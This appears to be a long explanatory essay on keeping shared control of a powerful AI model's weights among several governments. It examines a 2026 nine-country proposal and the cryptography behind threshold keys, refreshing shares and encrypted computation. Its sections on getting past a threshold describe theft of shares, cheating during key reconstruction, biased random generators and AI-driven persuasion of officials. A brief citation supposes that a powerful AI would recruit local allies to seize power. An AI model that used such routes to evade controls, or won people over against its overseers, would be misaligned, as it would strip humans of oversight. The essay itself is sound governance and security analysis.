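# Can Shared Control of an AI Survive When One Keyholder Pulls Far Ahead?

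## Shared control of an AI model: keyholders, thresholds and a 2026 proposal

Under shared control of an AI model, several parties, such as companies, research institutes or governments, hold power over the model, and none of them can use, change or release it alone. A bank vault that opens only when two managers turn their keys works on the same principle. For advanced AI, the idea exists mostly as proposals. A fairly detailed one from January 2026 would spread control of a very powerful model across nine countries.

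These parties would control the model's weights, a large file of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are most of what a trained model is, and they are easy to copy and very hard to recall. A developer who runs a model on its own machines can monitor users, cut some of them off, repair safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone else has downloaded. The new holder can train the copy further for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an autonomous agent and pass it on, and the developer may never find out. The paper deals with developers who publish weights on purpose, but the same applies to a stolen copy or one that a partner in a joint project secretly kept.

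Weights are no use without computers to run them, though. Moonshot, the developer of the openly published model Kimi K3, recommends running it on sixty-four or more accelerators (specialised AI chips). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from this that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient for having the model. A stray copy is therefore most useful to whoever already owns large data centres, which in a joint project is likely to be the strongest partner.

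Under an m-of-n threshold, any m of the n keyholders (the parties whose agreement matters) can act together, and fewer cannot. Usually each keyholder has a share, a piece of a secret that is useless until enough pieces are combined. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, a keyholder needs two others (m − 1) to act, and any three (n − m + 1) can block action by refusing. Raising m makes collusion harder, but it also makes it easier for absent or stubborn keyholders to block action. If m equals n, losing a single share makes it impossible to act.

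*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved research questions, calls this shared model governance. It means distributing control over a model's training or inference (the running of a finished model) so that either can go ahead only if all the parties agree. Read strictly, this definition describes the n-of-n case, which a lower threshold relaxes. The survey takes the idea from *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke and colleagues, 2023), which gives fairly practical reasons for it. Parties that pooled data, computers or researchers may want a say in how the profits are divided, and parties with different interests may want a say in what the model does. A firm might also share control with an outsider to prove that it complies with a law, since the outsider would then know how and when the firm uses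 the model.

An earlier research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), describes a form of shared control closer to arms control. In its example, an imaginary Alpha Institute worries about the risks that a Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology, so Alpha gives Beta some control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for the same control over Beta's. The simplest such system is a program that will not start until several users enter their passwords. A practical worry in *ARCHES* is that nobody will find the system worth sharing if stakeholders shut down their parts of it too often.

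A stronger reason to share control applies to very capable AI, because whoever sets its long-term aims may be settling questions that people are still arguing about. Advocates of shared control want to stop any one party from settling them alone. The arrangement therefore has to last until people have worked through those questions, which could take years or decades, and keyholders who start out evenly matched may not stay that way.

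### What a threshold can guard

"Six of nine must agree" is incomplete until someone adds what they must agree to. A threshold can guard at least four different things.

A threshold can guard the stored weights. The project encrypts the file, and the key can be reconstructed only when enough keyholders contribute their shares. This protection covers the least, because an ordinary computer has to hold the decrypted weights in memory to run the model. Once the keyholders unlock the weights for one agreed purpose, whoever operates the machines has them, and the threshold no longer controls their use.

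It can guard the running of the model, so that each use, or each period of use, needs fresh consent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists several ways to build this:

- In model splitting, each party keeps a separate part of the weights and the model works only when all the parts take part.
- Secure multi-party computation cuts every number into shares and lets the parties calculate with them, without any party seeing the whole.
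- Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stay encrypted throughout, and the parties then need all their private keys to read the result.
- An enclave is a protected area of a processor that is supposed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The chip gives the parties evidence of which program it is running, so they know how it will treat whatever they put in.

At the time of the 2024 survey, even the best methods of encrypted computation slowed a neural network about a hundredfold, and shared governance through enclaves was still hypothetical.

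Keyholders might be content to let one member run the model every day and still want a veto over further training, because further training can change what the model refuses to do and whom it serves. If the worry is about long-term aims, this veto probably matters more than a veto over use.

Finally, a threshold can protect the rules that define who counts as a keyholder, what m is, and which decisions need the full count. A strict rule for decryption gives little protection if a looser rule is enough to amend it. However, if six governments physically hold pieces of a key and vote to amend the treaty so that two of them lose their rights, those two still have their pieces.

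### How large a lead is decisive

A keyholder is the leading party if it can use an AI, from whatever source, that is far more capable than anything the other keyholders have. The others are its co-keyholders. For the purposes of shared control, the lead is decisive if the leading party could defeat, win over or do without its co-keyholders.

A decisive capability lead is a smaller advantage than the better-known "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) narrows it to having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power"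 and to keep that position indefinitely. These definitions all measure advantage against the whole world, whereas a decisive capability lead is measured against a handful of named partners and one lock. A party could therefore have such a lead and still be unable to dominate anybody.

The difference came up in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Participants were discussing an estimate that a billion-dollar project would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A participant called diegocaleiro thought this requirement was too strong, since a project could target a small, well-chosen part of the world. Paul Christiano replied that a project that starts stealing can expect the rest of the world to retaliate, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war. Both points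 apply to keyholders, who are a very small target but may have powerful allies.

A keyholder's lead is also relative. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI capability as a numbered scale and suggest that an advantage may depend on being at level 30 while competitors are at 15, rather than on reaching any particular level. On this view, progress alone does not damage shared control if the other keyholders keep pace.

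*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of a two-country AI race, distinguishes three measures of the leader's advantage. The capability gap is the difference in level at one moment, G(t) = F(t) − F_B(t), where F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is the number of months the leader could stop advancing and still be ahead. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the frontier, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month. With a hypothetical gap of 100 points and a δ of 10%, diffusion alone would reduce the gap to 90, 81 and then about 73 points in the first three months after the leader halts. Diffusion would never close the gap completely, so the follower would also need its own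 research to catch up. A leader with a calendar lag of one year may therefore have a catch-up time much shorter or longer than a year.

The gap measures how outmatched keyholders are on the day somebody attacks, and the catch-up time is roughly how long they would stay outmatched if the leader paused for them. The point at which a lead becomes decisive depends on the lock, so neither number gives it.

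Analysts disagree about whether leads this large will appear. AI systems that help to build better AI systems could turn a small early advantage into a much larger one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that such an "intelligence explosion" could very quickly give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states threatened with the loss of their nuclear deterrent could take countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome, and other analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves argue that if a developer cannot stop the best-resourced attackers from stealing its weights, competitors can keep catching up by theft, provided that they have the skill to use and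 improve what they steal.

That last argument is hard to reconcile with shared control, which only works if keyholders cannot take the weights. Security good enough to stop them would presumably protect the leading party's own models too, so theft would no longer narrow the gap between the parties.

A different doubt is that rivals will band together against whoever is in front. On this view, progress will be continuous and spread over many projects, and some rivals will always be only slightly behind. Daniel Kokotajlo described the view in order to dispute it in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Shared control depends on something similar happening, because the co-keyholders are already a coalition, and much depends on whether they stay united. In the 2014 reading group, JoshuaFox had cited the Spanish conquests in America as a case of a few hundred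 men defeating empires of millions. When another reader objected that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers, Kokotajlo answered that this was no objection, since a powerful AI would find local allies too.

### Three routes past a threshold

A leading party that wants to act without real consent can defeat the safeguards it helped to design. It might steal enough shares from other governments' computers, break the software that assembles the key, or read the decrypted weights from a chip meant to hide them. States already pose this kind of threat without help from superhuman AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that developers may need a government's help to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights.

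A keyholder that has pulled far ahead can instead persuade the others, without breaking any controls. The required number of governments give genuine signatures, but they do so because a far better advocate has talked them round, worked on their officials one at a time or misled them about what they were approving. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a nation could gain a decisive strategic advantage through disinformation, manipulation and "super-persuasion" rather than physical attack, cyberattack or economic strength. Using the same methods to win over a few dozen officials in a handful of capitals would be a much smaller task.

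The leading party may also be able to train an equivalent model from scratch, with its own computers and researchers. It would then need no shares or votes, and the jointly held weights would no longer matter much, even if they stayed secure.

These routes require different skills and leave different traces. A break-in may show up in a log, but successful persuasion looks exactly like the system working as intended. A large training run needs chips, electricity and time. A leading party can also combine these routes. If it needs five consents, it might win three by argument and steal the other two shares, so protection that is adequate against each method separately could still fall short.

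### The Forethought proposal of January 2026

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In January 2026 it published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can, and more cheaply. He proposes that a coalition of governments build AGI together, then develop superintelligence, and stop anyone else from getting there first.

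His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and COMSAT, a private company the US government had created for the purpose, managed Intelsat for its first fifteen years. Intelsat's members shared all the technical information. A reply in the paper's online discussion suggested that an AI version could hold some of it back, with founding members receiving only encrypted chunks of the weights.

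"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the semiconductor industry depends on them. The US would hold 52% of the votes. The other eight founders would share 15% of the equity, 10% would go to countries that keep to the rules, and further members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions would take a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explicitly describes a bargain in which the other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions and the US runs the project day to day. MacAskill thinks the US would not join on worse terms.

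The small number of decisions is where shared control comes in. Sorted by what each rule guards, the design looks like this:

| What the rule guards | What it takes to act |
|---|---|
| Stored weights | Two-thirds of the founding members, i.e. six of nine, agree to decrypt |
| Running the model | Deployment is a "major decision": two-thirds of votes plus two-thirds of founding members. Leaders of all founding members also have access to kill switches in the data centres |
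| Changing the model | The same double majority for alignment targets, the basic aims and limits that the developers give the AI |
| Changing the rules | In the draft treaty, two-thirds of votes for amendments, with no separate count of founding members |

The US needs five of the other eight keyholders to decrypt the weights, so any four of them can block it by refusing. Six of the eight could decrypt the weights without the US, but they could not lawfully deploy the model afterwards, because all the votes other than the US's total 48%.

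The last row of the table leaves out a discrepancy in MacAskill's note. In the body, he calls for two majorities on major decisions, one by vote share and one by count of founding members. The draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the vote share, even for amendments to the treaty. With 52% of all votes cast, the US would still need allies to reach that threshold. But votes follow equity, and companies may buy equity without getting votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer, the US would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The draft leaves open whether votes would be counted this way. The discrepancy is probably an oversight in a rough text, and a later draft could fix it in a line. Until then, the amendment clause lacks the separate count of founding members, which is the main constraint on the US.

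MacAskill intends both the kill switches and the split key to guard against defection by the US, which might, for example, take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US, partly to make the project more attractive to the US government and partly because electricity there is cheaper and easier to expand. After such a takeover, the US could gain an advantage without a secret rival model by using the project's own AI, which the founders had already agreed to unlock and which was already running in American data centres.

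Footnotes in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, qualify both the kill switches and the encryption. On kill switches that every founder can reach, MacAskill concedes that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." In a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own fraction if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. The co-keyholders could then withdraw their own computing power from a defecting US, but they could no longer switch off the American part. The main text calls for encryption "if technically feasible", and the footnote gives Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method for splitting a key, as an example. That method covers stored weights, but the note does not specify how the founders would keep control of the weights once they are running.

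The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also puts kill switches in other hands. In this scenario, which its makers call a recommendation and not a prediction, the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would control switches that could destroy computing power its rival had built under their deal if the deal broke down. The plan would also let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no project gets far ahead. MacAskill's plan instead concentrates development in one project and relies on the locks.

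Two other provisions affect how long the locks must hold. Members agree not to train models outside the project with more than 10^27 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations that training uses) unless the project approves and can check that the new model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The project can move that limit as algorithms improve. The treaty is also explicitly temporary. Permanent arrangements are due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, and one of MacAskill's aims is to avoid locking in major decisions before then. He also says that an intelligence explosion may be under way in the years just after AGI, so a gap between the founders could open fastest when they most need their vetoes.

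MacAskill calls the note's specifics "almost certainly off-base", and Forethought presents it as work in progress from a line of research it does not currently plan to continue. He has also grown more hesitant about the idea since first writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). The note is still useful here because, unlike most proposals of this kind, it gives numbers specific enough for readers to ask which four governments would have to say no.

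### What the design takes for granted

For the six-of-nine rule to restrain a US whose AI is far better than everyone else's, several things have to be true at once:

- The mathematics of the split key must hold against any amount of cleverness, so that a government with five shares is no closer to the weights than a government with one.
- The software that collects the shares, shows officials what they are approving and runs the model must do what the founders believe it does, and nothing else.
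- The hardware must keep decrypted weights from the people who own the building, and the kill switches must still work on the day a host country would prefer that they didn't.
- At least four of the other eight governments must go on refusing when they ought to refuse, even when the request comes from a much more persuasive partner.
- No member can build an equivalent model on its own, whether openly or in secret, and a limit of 10^27 FLOP, or whatever replaces it, must keep catching the training runs that matter.
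- The institutions must outlast the need that created them: the US has to keep honouring the treaty after it has stopped needing its partners' money and talent, unless some other leverage, such as their place in the chip supply chain, still gives it a reason to.

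## Secret sharing: what a more capable party still cannot break

The six-of-nine rule rests on secret sharing, a way of dividing a secret so that a set number of pieces recover it and fewer reveal nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979, and MacAskill's note gives it as an example. The proof that it is secure assumes no limit on the attacker's intelligence or computing power, so it is the one part of a shared-control system that a capability lead cannot directly weaken.

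*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five must be missing the key to at least one lock. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys. Nine governments that also required six members to be present would need 126 locks, and each would hold 56 keys. Shamir's method replaces each member's keys with a single number.

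### A secret hidden on a line

It takes two points to determine a straight line. For a 2-of-3 threshold, the person who splits the secret (the dealer) draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, then gives each keyholder one point on the line.

The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Suppose the secret is 11. The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 16, happens to get 5, and uses f(x) = 11 + 5x:

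- Keyholder 1 receives f(1) = 16.
- Keyholder 2 receives f(2) = 21, which becomes 4.
- Keyholder 3 receives f(3) = 26, which becomes 9.

Any two keyholders can recover the secret. From the first point to the second, the line changes by 4 − 16 = −12, which is the same as 5 modulo 17, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from the first point gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. Keyholders 1 and 3 see a change of −7 over two steps, which is the same as 10 modulo 17, so they also find a slope of 5.

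Keyholder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 16, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 15, and so on up to a secret of 16, which would require a slope of 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope. All 17 secrets are therefore still equally likely, as they were before keyholder 1 received anything.

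Higher thresholds use curves. For six-of-nine, the dealer picks five random numbers, a₁ to a₅, and uses the polynomial f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵, where s is the secret. Its degree (the highest power of x) is 5, so six points determine it. With only five points, exactly one such curve passes through them for each candidate secret, so a government with five shares learns no more about the secret from them than a government with one share.

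A capability lead doesn't change this, because greater skill only helps to find answers that the available data determine. A superhuman AI with five shares could instantly list every candidate secret, but it would have no way to tell which one was right. This protection, called information-theoretic security, covers only what the shares reveal. A leading party that helped to train the model may already know a great deal about its design and data, and splitting the weights doesn't remove that knowledge.

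### Sharing the key or sharing the weights

Founders who want to store a model this way can either encrypt the weights and split only the key, or split the weights themselves.

The usual choice would be to encrypt the weights with a 256-bit key and split the key into shares, since each share is then only 32 bytes long. Five shares still reveal nothing about the key. But the encrypted file is much longer than the key, so in practice only one key will decrypt it into a working model. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try all 2^256 keys and recognise the right one without any shares. The weights therefore have only computational security, which lasts as long as no one can do this search or find a shortcut.

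Nobody will find the key by trying every possibility. There are about 10^77 keys, and a machine that tried 10^30 of them every second would need about 10^47 seconds. The remaining risk is that the leading party finds a mathematical shortcut. It can copy the encrypted file on the first day and work on it for decades, and the other keyholders cannot recall or re-encrypt that copy.

If the weights themselves are split, there is no encrypted file to attack. Shamir suggests cutting long data into blocks and sharing each block separately, which makes each share no larger than the original. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. Nine keyholders would each hold 2 TB, or 18 TB in total, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Sending one share over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes.

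| | Share a 256-bit key | Share the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one share | 32 bytes | 2 TB |
| Total storage | One 2 TB encrypted file, plus 288 bytes | 18 TB |
| Security of the stored weights | Computational | Information-theoretic |
| What would expose them to a party with five shares | A sixth share, or a shortcut through the cipher | A sixth share |

Secret sharing also requires many random numbers. A six-of-nine scheme needs five new ones for every parameter, about 10 TB in all, and they must come from a physical source of randomness. If a program generates them from a short seed instead, an attacker can try to work out the seed, and the weights are again only computationally secure.

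### AI-assisted codebreaking in 2026

The value of the second design depends on how likely a shortcut is. In 2026, AI models began to find new shortcuts, but none that would open an encrypted file of weights.

The natural cipher for such a file is AES, the standard for stored data since 2001. AES scrambles data in repeated steps called rounds. In July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The work cost roughly $100,000. The attack is still far from practical, because someone would first have to encrypt 2^105 inputs of the attacker's choosing under the secret key. A 2 TB file contains only about 2^37 AES blocks, and a thief would have chosen none of them. AES with a 256-bit key also uses 14 rounds rather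 than 10.

In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) points out that the model found no stronger attack on AES, let alone one on all ten rounds. He thinks this failure may matter more than what the model did find.

Anthropic's other July result did more damage. In about 60 hours, Mythos found an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) that had survived two years of expert review. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) why the two results differ so much. The designers of ciphers like AES, where both sides hold the same key, can combine many messy operations that are hard to untangle. Public-key methods, which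 let strangers communicate securely, need a tidy mathematical structure with a secret way to reverse the computation, and people have found only a handful of these. Green sees far more room for AI to make progress on public-key methods.

In November Anthropic published a result about one of those structures. Its models had found a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two new US encryption standards are based on these problems. About two dozen cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess the result. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the number of operations the attack needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had expected. But at the sizes in use, the attack is far worse than older ones and would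 need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. CIRG expects improvements soon and does not know whether they will threaten practical systems. Anthropic found no better attack on these systems for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure.

A similar case is OpenAI's announcement in October that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, takes no position on the proof but calculates that the new algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

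Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, reports that no practical break of RSA has come to light, despite online claims in late November that AI had broken it. RSA is an older public-key method that protects much of the internet. In a joint statement of 2 December, the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and two other federal bodies acknowledged that AI companies have made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the statement referred to Anthropic's lattice work. The NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

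Shared control may need to last until 2045, so present-day attacks are a poor guide. Anthropic says that within a year its models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that human reviewers had missed. In The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says it would be "a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived. AES is probably among the most likely to survive, but a project that shares only the key depends on it for as long as any copy of the encrypted file exists. Sharing the file itself removes that dependence and takes only 18 TB of storage.

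Errors in proofs are another risk. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks for AI models, led to the discovery of a mistake in the published security proof of an encryption scheme called KINDI. The proof of Shamir's scheme is very unlikely to contain a similar mistake, since it is one paragraph long and anyone who knows some algebra can check it.

The way the shares are delivered can undo this protection. If the dealer sends them over the internet under public-key encryption, an eavesdropper can record the traffic and wait for a way to read it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Six recorded shares would yield the weights as soon as the encryption failed. Information-theoretic security therefore requires couriers carrying drives, or some other channel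 that does not depend on a hard mathematical problem.

### What the proof takes for granted

Shamir's proof assumes that an honest dealer split the secret properly and kept no copy. For an AI model, the dealer is whoever has the finished weights, in readable form, on the machines that trained them. In the nine-country project, the US would manage daily work and host half the computing power, so the dealer could easily be the US, the party that the threshold is meant to restrain. Anyone with a copy made before the split would not need any of the nine shares. Verifiable secret sharing lets keyholders confirm that their shares fit together, but no mathematics can show that the dealer deleted its own copy.

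The keyholders can create a random key without a dealer. Each of the nine picks a random number and splits it among all nine. Each then adds up the pieces it receives, and the results are shares of a total that nobody has ever seen. This works because any random number can serve as a key. Weights come out of a training run, so somebody has them before they can be split. If the project shares only a key, somebody still has to encrypt the weights.

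The random numbers also have to be unpredictable. Suppose keyholder 1 in the small example learns that the dealer's faulty generator only produces slopes of 5 or 6. Its share is 16, so the secret must be 11 or 10. A leading party that supplied the generator, or understood it better than its makers, could create or exploit such a flaw without stealing anything.

The guarantee also ends once a party has m shares, however it obtained them. The mathematics does not cover how well nine governments protect their shares.

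Shamir's basic scheme also does not detect lies when keyholders meet to recover the secret. Keyholders 1 and 2 can calculate the secret as twice the first share minus the second, which gives 32 − 4 = 28, which becomes 11. If keyholder 2 submits 5 instead of 4, the answer comes out as 10. Keyholder 1 believes this answer, but keyholder 2 knows that its lie lowered the result by one, so it adds one back and is the only party with the true secret. The same trick works with six keyholders and a trillion parameters. A dealer can prevent it with little extra work by attaching a check value to every share, but the basic scheme does not include check values, so someone has to remember to ask for them.

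### Refreshing the shares

If the shares never change, a thief has unlimited time to collect them. The thief might steal one government's share unnoticed in 2031 and another's in 2034, and six shares stolen over twenty years would be enough to reconstruct the secret.

Shamir had already proposed a remedy in which the dealer draws a new curve through the same secret and hands out new shares, which do not combine with the old ones. But somebody would need to have the secret each time new shares were dealt. In 1991 Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung studied defences against an attacker who moves from one computer to another, and in 1995 Amir Herzberg and colleagues worked out proactive secret sharing, in which the keyholders refresh their shares without ever reassembling the secret.

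Keyholders can change their shares without changing the secret by adding the values of a line or curve that equals zero at x = 0. In the 2-of-3 example, take the line 3x, whose values at the three points are 3, 6 and 9. Adding these to the old shares of 16, 4 and 9 gives 2, 10 and 1, modulo 17. The new shares lie on 11 + 8x, so the secret is still 11. A thief who combined keyholder 1's old share with keyholder 2's new one would calculate 2 × 16 − 10 = 22, which becomes 5 instead of 11. In the full method, every keyholder contributes a random line or curve that equals zero at x = 0, and everyone adds all the contributions to their shares, so no keyholder knows the total change.

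Suppose a thief steals one share a month and needs six to reconstruct the weights. Without refreshing, the thief would have the weights in six months. If the nine founders refresh the shares every quarter, the thief never holds more than about three valid ones. If the thief is the leading party, its own share brings the total to only four. To succeed, it would have to steal five shares within a quarter, or one every 18 days. With monthly refreshes, it would have to steal one every six days.

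The calculation assumes that thefts happen one at a time and that each gives the thief a share only once. A party with a decisive lead in security engineering might overcome both limits. If the nine founders stored their shares on similar machines, a single unknown flaw could expose all of them in an afternoon, and no realistic refresh schedule would help. Lasting access is just as bad, since a thief who stays inside a keyholder's computer receives each new share along with its owner. The thief can also update a stolen share from outside by reading the refresh messages sent to that keyholder. To defeat the defence, the leading party must therefore compromise five governments between two refreshes, or break into them more slowly and keep its access. Using different hardware and software at each site, and clean machines at every refresh, would protect against this better than a larger m.

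Keyholders must also delete their old shares. If they keep backups from every quarter, the thief could collect six shares from the same quarter.

Refreshing can also determine who counts as a keyholder. Governments that lose their rights under an amended treaty still have their pieces, but the remaining members can refresh without them, and the old pieces then no longer combine with the new ones. Any six founders could exclude the other three in the same way, or redistribute the secret under a different threshold. Four founders can block this by refusing to take part, because the other five are too few to do it, but a minority of three has only the treaty to protect it.

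The amount of data sent at each refresh depends on what the project shares. For a 256-bit key, the nine founders would exchange about two kilobytes in total. For two-terabyte shares, each founder would send 2 TB to each of the eight others, for a total of 144 TB. That is manageable every quarter, but the messages again need couriers, or encryption that might one day fail.

### Computing without reassembling the secret

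Secret sharing, as described so far, keeps a model safe only until six keyholders bring their shares together on one machine to run it.

Secure multi-party computation avoids this. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson showed that parties can carry out any calculation on shared secrets with information-theoretic security, if enough of them are honest. Another team, David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, showed the same that year. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so we only need to see how shares behave under each.

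Keyholders can easily add two shared secrets without seeing either one. Suppose the secret 11 has shares 16, 4 and 9, and a second secret, 3, has shares 5, 7 and 9, taken from the line 3 + 2x. Each keyholder adds its own two shares, which gives 4, 11 and 1. Any two of these results are enough to recover 14, the sum of the secrets.

Multiplication is harder. If each keyholder multiplies their two shares, they get 12, 11 and 13, which no longer lie on a line. Multiplying 11 + 5x by 3 + 2x produces a term in x², so the points lie on a curve of degree 2, and the keyholders need all three to find the hidden product, which is 33, or 16 modulo 17. If the first two keyholders treated their points as a line, they would get 13. The keyholders can exchange further messages to turn the result back into ordinary 2-of-3 shares, but they need all three shares for the multiplication itself.

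Six-of-nine sharing doesn't provide enough shares to multiply two secrets. The curves have degree 5, so their product has degree 10, and finding it takes eleven shares. In general, an m-of-n scheme needs 2m − 1 shares to multiply, so with nine keyholders m can be at most 5. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson also proved that a different protocol would not remove the limit, because some functions have no information-theoretically secure protocol if half or more of the parties might pool what they know. A trusted outsider could lift the limit by handing out correlated random numbers before each calculation, but the founders would have to trust the outsider, as they would a dealer, every time the model ran.

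A five-of-nine rule only just works, because the product of two degree-4 curves has degree 8 and needs nine shares. All nine keyholders must take part in every multiplication, so any one of them can stop the model by disconnecting. The effect is close to that of MacAskill's kill switches for every founder, and the US may like it no better. The US would also need only four partners to reassemble the weights, instead of the five it would need under a six-of-nine rule. The founders must choose between the six-of-nine rule for stored weights and information-theoretic security for running ones.

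The nine must also follow the protocol. Nine points are exactly enough to fix a curve of degree 8, so there is no spare point to expose a false one. The 1988 protocols can withstand outright cheating only when fewer than a third of the parties cheat, which means at most two of the nine keyholders. Tolerating two cheaters this way would mean a three-of-nine rule, under which the US would need only two allies to reassemble the weights. Later protocols tolerate more cheaters, but they require a reliable way of broadcasting messages and have a tiny chance of failure.

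Homomorphic encryption avoids the shortage of shares. One machine does all the work on encrypted numbers, and the keyholders use their shares only to decrypt the answer, so six-of-nine is possible. But its security is computational, and the common schemes rest on structured lattices, the family that Anthropic's models attacked in November. According to CIRG, the new attack improves relative to older ones as the lattice's degree grows. The US standards use a degree of 256, while *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running language models under homomorphic encryption, uses 65,536. CIRG's estimate of the resources the attack needs does not cover such lattices, so it is unclear how much of the safety margin remains. The attack would still need an enormous quantum computer. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, told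 researchers that "we desperately need" other foundations for computing on encrypted data.

The final decryption is also risky because one encrypted number looks much like another. A keyholder asked to help decrypt an answer could be helping to decrypt a piece of the weights instead. Keyholders need proof of where each number came from, so they depend on software that reports its origin accurately.

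### What encrypted computation costs

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that both methods are still far from able to run a frontier model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and ordinary chatbots produce dozens per second.

| System | What it ran | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption, October 2026 | GPT-2 small, one H100 chip | 544 seconds per token, after 4,630 seconds to read the prompt |
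| Homomorphic encryption, September 2026 | A genomic model | About 6,600 seconds for one complete run |
| Multi-party computation, three parties (an older result) | A model with 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per token |

The GPT-2 figure comes from Kanpak and Unat (2026), *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has about 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a current model's. Each operation on encrypted numbers adds a little noise, which the system must reduce through a slow procedure called bootstrapping before the noise overwhelms the data. Kanpak and Unat stored earlier results to cut the number of bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072, and all their improvements together reduced the time from 4,715 seconds. Even so, a 500-token answer would take more than three days. Their server does all the work alone, which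 is the hardest case.

Other systems have the user's computer help by re-encrypting intermediate results. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) used this approach after a version without such help ran out of memory on an 80 GB chip. *Cachemir* has handled Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Spreading the work over many chips is also difficult, because even a single encrypted token is a lot of data to send. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes a design for this and claims that no earlier system could scale.

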